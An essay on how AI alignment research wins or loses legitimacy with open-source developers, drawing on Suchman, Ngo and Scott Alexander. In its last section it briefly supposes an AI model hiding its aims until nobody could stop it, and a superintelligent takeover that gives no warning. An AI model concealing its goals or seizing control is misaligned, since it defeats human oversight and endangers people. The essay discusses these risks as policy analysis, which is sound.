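Alignment researchers have a problem that money is unlikely to solve, because they want influence over a technology that other people also build and use. Mark Suchman, an American sociologist, described what such a group needs in a 1995 article on how organisations manage their legitimacy. He defined legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of the society around it. He distinguished three kinds:

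- **Pragmatic legitimacy** comes from usefulness. An audience supports an organisation because it gets something it wants.
- **Moral legitimacy** comes from approval. People think the organisation is doing the right thing, whether or not they benefit.
- **Cognitive legitimacy** comes from being taken for granted. People understand what the organisation is for and can hardly imagine doing without it.

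Suchman thought that legitimacy becomes harder to win, and harder to manipulate, as one goes down this list, but that it also lasts longer.

Alignment research has more pragmatic legitimacy among open developers than their complaints suggest. They use its products every day, because the methods that teach a model to refuse also teach it to follow instructions. EleutherAI's software for testing models has become a standard tool, and people have downloaded the group's models more than 100 million times. Open developers reject work that makes a model less useful to them. In the r/LocalLLaMA study, members wanted to set their own safety standards, which requires some way of steering a model. The evidence is indirect, since no good survey covers these developers.

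Moral approval is weaker. Suchman noted that people may judge an organisation by its results, procedures, structure or leaders, and these communities have found fault with all four. On results, many people are swayed by the absence of the feared pandemic, although this proves little. 1a3orn objected to the procedure of the early research on biological weapons, which had no control group. Critics of the field's structure complain about its few overlapping donors. Sam Bankman-Fried damaged trust in the field's leaders. The sharpest moral criticism of Anthropic now comes from other safety researchers, which may help the field's standing with outsiders who had assumed that researchers would always defend the company.

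Very little of alignment research is taken for granted. Its purpose is hard to see for people who cannot tell whether "safety" means politeness, protection from hacking or human survival. Testing models for dangerous abilities is the closest to an exception. Even Howard Lutnick kept the tests when he dropped the word "safety", and few people now ask why a government would want to know whether a model can hack into a bank.

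A field's legitimacy is separate from whether its claims are true. Medicine was widely trusted but wrong when doctors bled their patients, and alignment researchers could be right about the danger even if most programmers think they are cranks. But researchers who need other people's cooperation cannot ignore what those people think of them.

### Proposals for earning trust

One common proposal is to separate a company's content rules from its alignment work. A company could assign them to different teams and document them separately, so that nobody would blame research on deception when a model refuses to tell a joke. This would help people understand the field, but the separation can never be complete, because both teams train the same model, often by the same method, and a user sees only one answer.

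Publishing methods and tools would do more, because critics could use and check them. The filtering study is a good model. The researchers withheld only the removed documents, which was right because a convenient collection of them is what an attacker would need. Most safety research involves no such material and could be fully open.

Disclosing funding is easy and fair, but it probably won't end suspicion. Disclosure allowed the critics who made the "psyop" accusation to map the network. A donation can also mislead readers about what the donor believes. Vitalik Buterin made his 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute after the creators of a joke coin sent him half its supply. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he has since said that the gift does not mean he supports the institute's current politics. He thinks large political campaigns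 about AI could bring authoritarian rule or a global backlash.

Suchman suggested that an organisation that has lost trust should invite outsiders to watch it. For alignment research, the most convincing outsiders would be people who expect it to be wrong. A safety institute and a group of open-source developers could design a test of marginal risk together, agree in advance what result would change their minds, and publish the outcome either way. This would cost far less than an election. In his November essay, Buterin borrowed Scott Alexander's distinction between logical argument, which works better for people who are right, and rhetoric and force, which work equally well for anyone. A jointly designed experiment belongs with logical argument, unlike attack advertisements and paid influencers.

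### Ngo's advice on power

Ngo (2024), advising the AI safety community from within, called it "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, recruits students, and tries to keep model weights from being released. Ngo did not consider this selfish or always mistaken, but outsiders cannot see motives, so they look at who gains power and resist. He counted the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI among the results.

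He recommended that safety advocates put more effort into legitimate work, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power. He also advised them to care less about whether officials already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, since the danger will become obvious to competent people in time. He later added a point which he thought might be the most important, that people who believe it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome will try to control everyone else, provoke resistance, grow more worried and seek still more control.

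In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested that a proposal should by default do nothing in about 20% of the scenarios its supporters worry about, because covering the last fifth provokes much more opposition than covering the rest. If all the scenarios matter equally, a complete proposal is better than one that covers 80% of them only if it is more than 80% as likely to be adopted. If the modest proposal has a 30% chance of adoption, the complete one needs more than 24%, and seeking to restrict open models has usually reduced a proposal's chance by more than those six percentage points.

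For people who expect disaster to come from a large company or a government, Ngo thought open models belonged in the neglected fifth. He accepted that this advice would not suit people who expect many competing AIs to push humans aside, as Hendrycks has argued, but he thought those people were wrong.

Critics answered that Ngo's own employer, OpenAI, was seeking far more power than any safety group. Ngo had mentioned that AI companies seek power too, but he thought everyone already knew it. He has become much harsher since leaving OpenAI, and now thinks the most important lesson of the past decade is how AI companies captured "AI safety" and what would have prevented it. That fits his original argument fairly well, because a community that wants influence over powerful companies will be tempted to join them.

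A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the 2024 post a score of zero for a different reason. The reviewer accepted its facts but argued that any subject that matters in American politics becomes polarised, so safety advocates could not have avoided a fight by being more cooperative. In the reviewer's view, they have to choose between keeping AI obscure and getting laws passed. This may be true of the two parties, but it is less convincing about hobbyists and open-source developers, who had specific complaints that advocates could have addressed, as Scott Wiener did when he amended his bill.

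### When a necessary measure is unpopular

All this advice assumes there is time to win people over. Safety researchers can reply that some risks may require unpopular measures, and that a group that waits for general approval will act too late. If a model could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, there might be no earlier accident to change public opinion.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written a month after the July 2026 letter in defence of open models, proposes a way to tell such risks from the others. He thinks the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but readily supports harsh measures once one has begun. He therefore argues that safety advocates should use their limited political influence only where waiting for the first warning would be fatal.

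He argues that a takeover by superintelligent AI passes this test because a clever enough system would give no warning. Hacking does not, because governments would react long before the internet collapsed. He thinks, less confidently, that bioterrorism also fails the test. He expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and the first small success to cause a panic. But he admits that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack first.

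Alexander is neutral on open weights and says that most safety organisations are too. He knows of none that focuses mainly on opposing them, though a few have proposed rules that would restrict them as a side effect. If he is right, hobbyists have somewhat exaggerated how much safety organisations oppose open weights.

A serious weakness of his approach is that a government could ban new releases after the first disaster but could not recall the model that caused it. He relies partly on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their owners time to prepare defences. Six months may be long enough to defend software but not to develop vaccines.

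An unpopular measure can also have some of the moral legitimacy Suchman described. People often accept a verdict they dislike because they accept the court's authority. If a legislature passed a temporary limit on training, with published evidence and an expiry date, many open-source developers would be angry, but they would know who had decided it and how to get it repealed. Anthropic's customers knew neither in June, when the government shut down Fable 5 with an unpublished letter.

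For now, Alexander would rather let the defenders of open models try to prove him wrong. He thinks they have a point about freedom, since a downloaded model is the only kind a user can own, and he expects them to lose eventually anyway. He apologized in case he had misjudged this: "if this ends up destroying the world, sorry, I meant well."
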